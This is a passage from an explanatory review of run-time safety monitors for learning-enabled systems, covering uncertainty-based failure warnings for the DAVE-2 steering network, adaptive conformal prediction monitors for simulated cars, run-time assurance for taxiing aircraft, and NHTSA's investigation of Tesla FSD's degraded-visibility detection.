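In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured how early dropout and ensembles could warn of a failure. They trained new copies of DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle, on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. They used the spread of the predicted steering angles as the uncertainty score.

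They computed the scores on existing recordings of simulated drives at 30 mph, which contained 265 failures. Some drives were in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others were in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group was in sunshine, but used networks that earlier researchers had deliberately made faulty.

Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in each short window of normal driving, fitted a gamma distribution to these maxima, and set the threshold at its 99.9% quantile for ensembles and its 99% quantile for dropout. If each window lasts one second, these thresholds allow about 3.6 false alarms an hour on familiar roads for ensembles and 36 for dropout.

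The table compares an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 32 passes, and SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image. It shows the share of failures each one detected in windows 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the car left the track, and the share of alarms that were correct for the 3-second window.

| Drives | Monitor | Detected, 1 s | Detected, 2 s | Detected, 3 s | Alarms that were right, 3 s |
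|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | Ensemble | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Extreme conditions | Dropout | 93% | 100% | 96% | 23% |
| Extreme conditions | SelfOracle | 100% | 96% | 89% | 70% |
| Milder weather | Ensemble | 100% | 97% | 70% | 72% |
| Milder weather | Dropout | 100% | 86% | 63% | 21% |
| Milder weather | SelfOracle | 98% | 91% | 62% | 33% |
| Faulty networks | Ensemble | 100% | 96% | 81% | 100% |
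| Faulty networks | Dropout | 100% | 98% | 88% | 60% |
| Faulty networks | SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% | 56% |

At 30 mph on a dry road, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 2.6 seconds of warning to stop, so the 3-second column applies. In that column, the ensemble missed 30% of the failures in milder weather. An automatic brake needs about 1.3 seconds, so it could use the 2-second warnings, and the ensemble missed only 3% of failures in that column. The real warning may be somewhat shorter, because the highest score can come at the end of a window.

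In extreme conditions, more than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five networks were false, although Grewal and colleagues claim in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with few networks. An ensemble of 50 had no false alarms in those conditions, but 28% of its alarms were false in milder weather at 3 seconds. Grewal and colleagues also describe the count of false alarms in two ways, taking it from normal drives in one place and saying in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions.

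On ordinary roads, failures would be much rarer than in these recordings, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The results may also overstate how well the monitors work, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings and thresholds using the same failures on which they report results.

The drives were recordings, so no alarm slowed the car, and the scores came from different networks than the ones that had steered it. That difference matters most where the steering network was faulty. A sound ensemble can't detect a fault in another network's weights, so its scores probably rose because the car had drifted to an unusual position. If a real car's own ensemble shared the fault, it might give no such warning.

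Computing time was not an obstacle. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, the ensemble of 50 took 17.7 and dropout took 13.6. DAVE-2 is a small network, though, with each copy taking up less than 5 megabytes.

### Predicting unsafe movements directly

A monitor can also predict whether the machine is about to break a safety rule, without checking whether its images resemble the training data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a standard balancing task. A controller kept a pole upright on a moving cart even when the pole's mass differed from its mass in training, so an alarm about unfamiliar data would have been unnecessary.

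The monitor predicts a car's next five positions from its last five. It then computes the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required distance. If the car must stay 0.30 metres from the walls and the smallest predicted distance is 0.50 metres, the margin is 0.20 metres.

The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor compares the margin with an allowance $C_t$ based on recent errors and raises an alarm if the margin is smaller. With an allowance of 0.15 the car in the example carries on, and with 0.25 it triggers an alarm. Ordinary conformal prediction would fix the allowance in advance. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps changing it:

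$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma\,(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target error rate, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. The allowance is the $(1-\delta_t)$ quantile of the recorded errors, so a lower $\delta_t$ makes the monitor more cautious. Lin and colleagues use $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. Each excessive error lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045 and each acceptable one raises it by 0.0005, so the changes balance when one error in ten is excessive.

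This guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but only for the average over time. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors within the allowance is at least $0.9 - 21/T$ for these settings, which is 79.5% after 200 steps, the longest run in the first case study. The errors above the allowance could all occur at the corners, where the car is most likely to crash. Even if the monitor never raises an alarm, the theorem guarantees only that the car satisfies the safety rule at about 90% of steps in the long run, so the car could still collide.

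The second part of the method is incremental learning. The monitor saves the movements it predicted badly, groups similar ones, and trains an additional predictor for each group. At run time, it uses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent movements.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars. The first was a model car that drove through a square of hallways using 21 lidar distances. In the tests, they either removed some of these distances or added noise. The second was a race car on a track with more vehicles than in training. The table gives the share of safety violations each monitor predicted, the share of its alarms that were right, and its average warning time in steps, up to a maximum of five.

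| Test | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were right | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar distances missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| Five lidar distances missing | Adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| Five lidar distances missing | Allowance and learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Heaviest lidar noise | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| Heaviest lidar noise | Adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
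| Heaviest lidar noise | Allowance and learning | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | Adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Allowance and learning | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The adaptive allowance alone helped a lot with noise and with extra vehicles, but not with missing lidar distances. Learning made up for this but caused more false alarms. Learning also requires examples of the new condition and thousands of passes through the saved data, so a car that loses five lidar distances for the first time would have only the adaptive allowance, which predicted 56% of violations.

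Lin and colleagues also tried robust conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee only for shifts up to a fixed size. All the shifts they tested were larger than that, and the method often predicted fewer violations than the unadjusted prediction did.

The largest limitation for perception is that the monitor receives error-free data on the car's state, the map and every obstacle. The lidar faults affected only the controller. If the monitor relied on a camera network's wrong estimates, it could miss the error, as ModelPlex could, and its record of past errors would be wrong too. The method therefore complements a perception monitor but can't replace one.

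### Aircraft and physical robots

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, put run-time monitors around a network that guides an aircraft while it taxis. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxiing aircraft can stop as a fallback. At 10 m/s, with gentle braking of 2 m/s², it stops within 25 metres, and a one-second detection delay adds 10 metres.

Run-time assurance lets the network steer as long as the monitors detect no problem, and otherwise switches to a simpler response that engineers can verify. The engineers have to show that the monitors detect dangerous errors early enough and that the simpler response is safe from wherever the aircraft is when the switch happens, but they don't have to prove that the network is always right. If a monitor reacts only once the aircraft has reached the edge of the runway, there may be no safe response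 left.

The tests of ModelGuard on a model car and of recency prediction on a docking robot measured how early an alarm would come. The machine didn't respond to the alarm in either test, so the tests don't show that a fallback would have prevented the failure.

Rahman and colleagues describe older work that went further by acting on the monitor's output. Saxena and colleagues trained the vision system of a four-rotor drone to recognize when its navigation was failing and to respond. Gurau and colleagues used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and used that prediction to grant or deny autonomous operation.

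Deciding before the robot sets off avoids having to react quickly to an alarm during the journey. But this works only in places the robot has already visited, and fog that arrives along the way could make the prediction outdated.

### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a monitor for degraded camera images, and public records describe some of the monitor's failures. FSD perceives the road only through cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed the monitor when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The monitor is meant to recognize conditions such as glare and airborne dust and warn the driver.

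NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. It closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that officials were also checking whether six other crashes were related.

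In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

One second before impact, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 28 metres from the obstacle, but it needs 64 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road, even with no reaction time. An alert at that point can therefore be useless to the driver, but a test that ignores timing would still count the problem as detected.

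Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

These findings are not a ruling that the cars are defective. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla and dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect" in which the monitor fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

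In the letter, NHTSA asks for the same quantities that go into a time budget, namely how long the system takes to recognize a condition after it comes into view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement.

The public records don't show which monitoring method Tesla uses. The letter asks how the system identifies an obstructed view and suggests "confidence scores, sensor status monitoring, etc." as possible answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that Tesla had redacted, or asked to redact, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page. The crashes are evidence that a deployed monitor can fail, but they don't show whether confidence scores, weight sampling or some other method failed.

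NHTSA's investigation can't provide a missed-alarm rate because it starts from crashes. It leaves out the times when the monitor warned the driver early enough and those when it missed a problem but no crash followed. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. It has asked for monthly mileage with FSD in use, which would allow a crash rate per mile. A missed-alarm rate would also require a record of how often the cameras' view was impaired.
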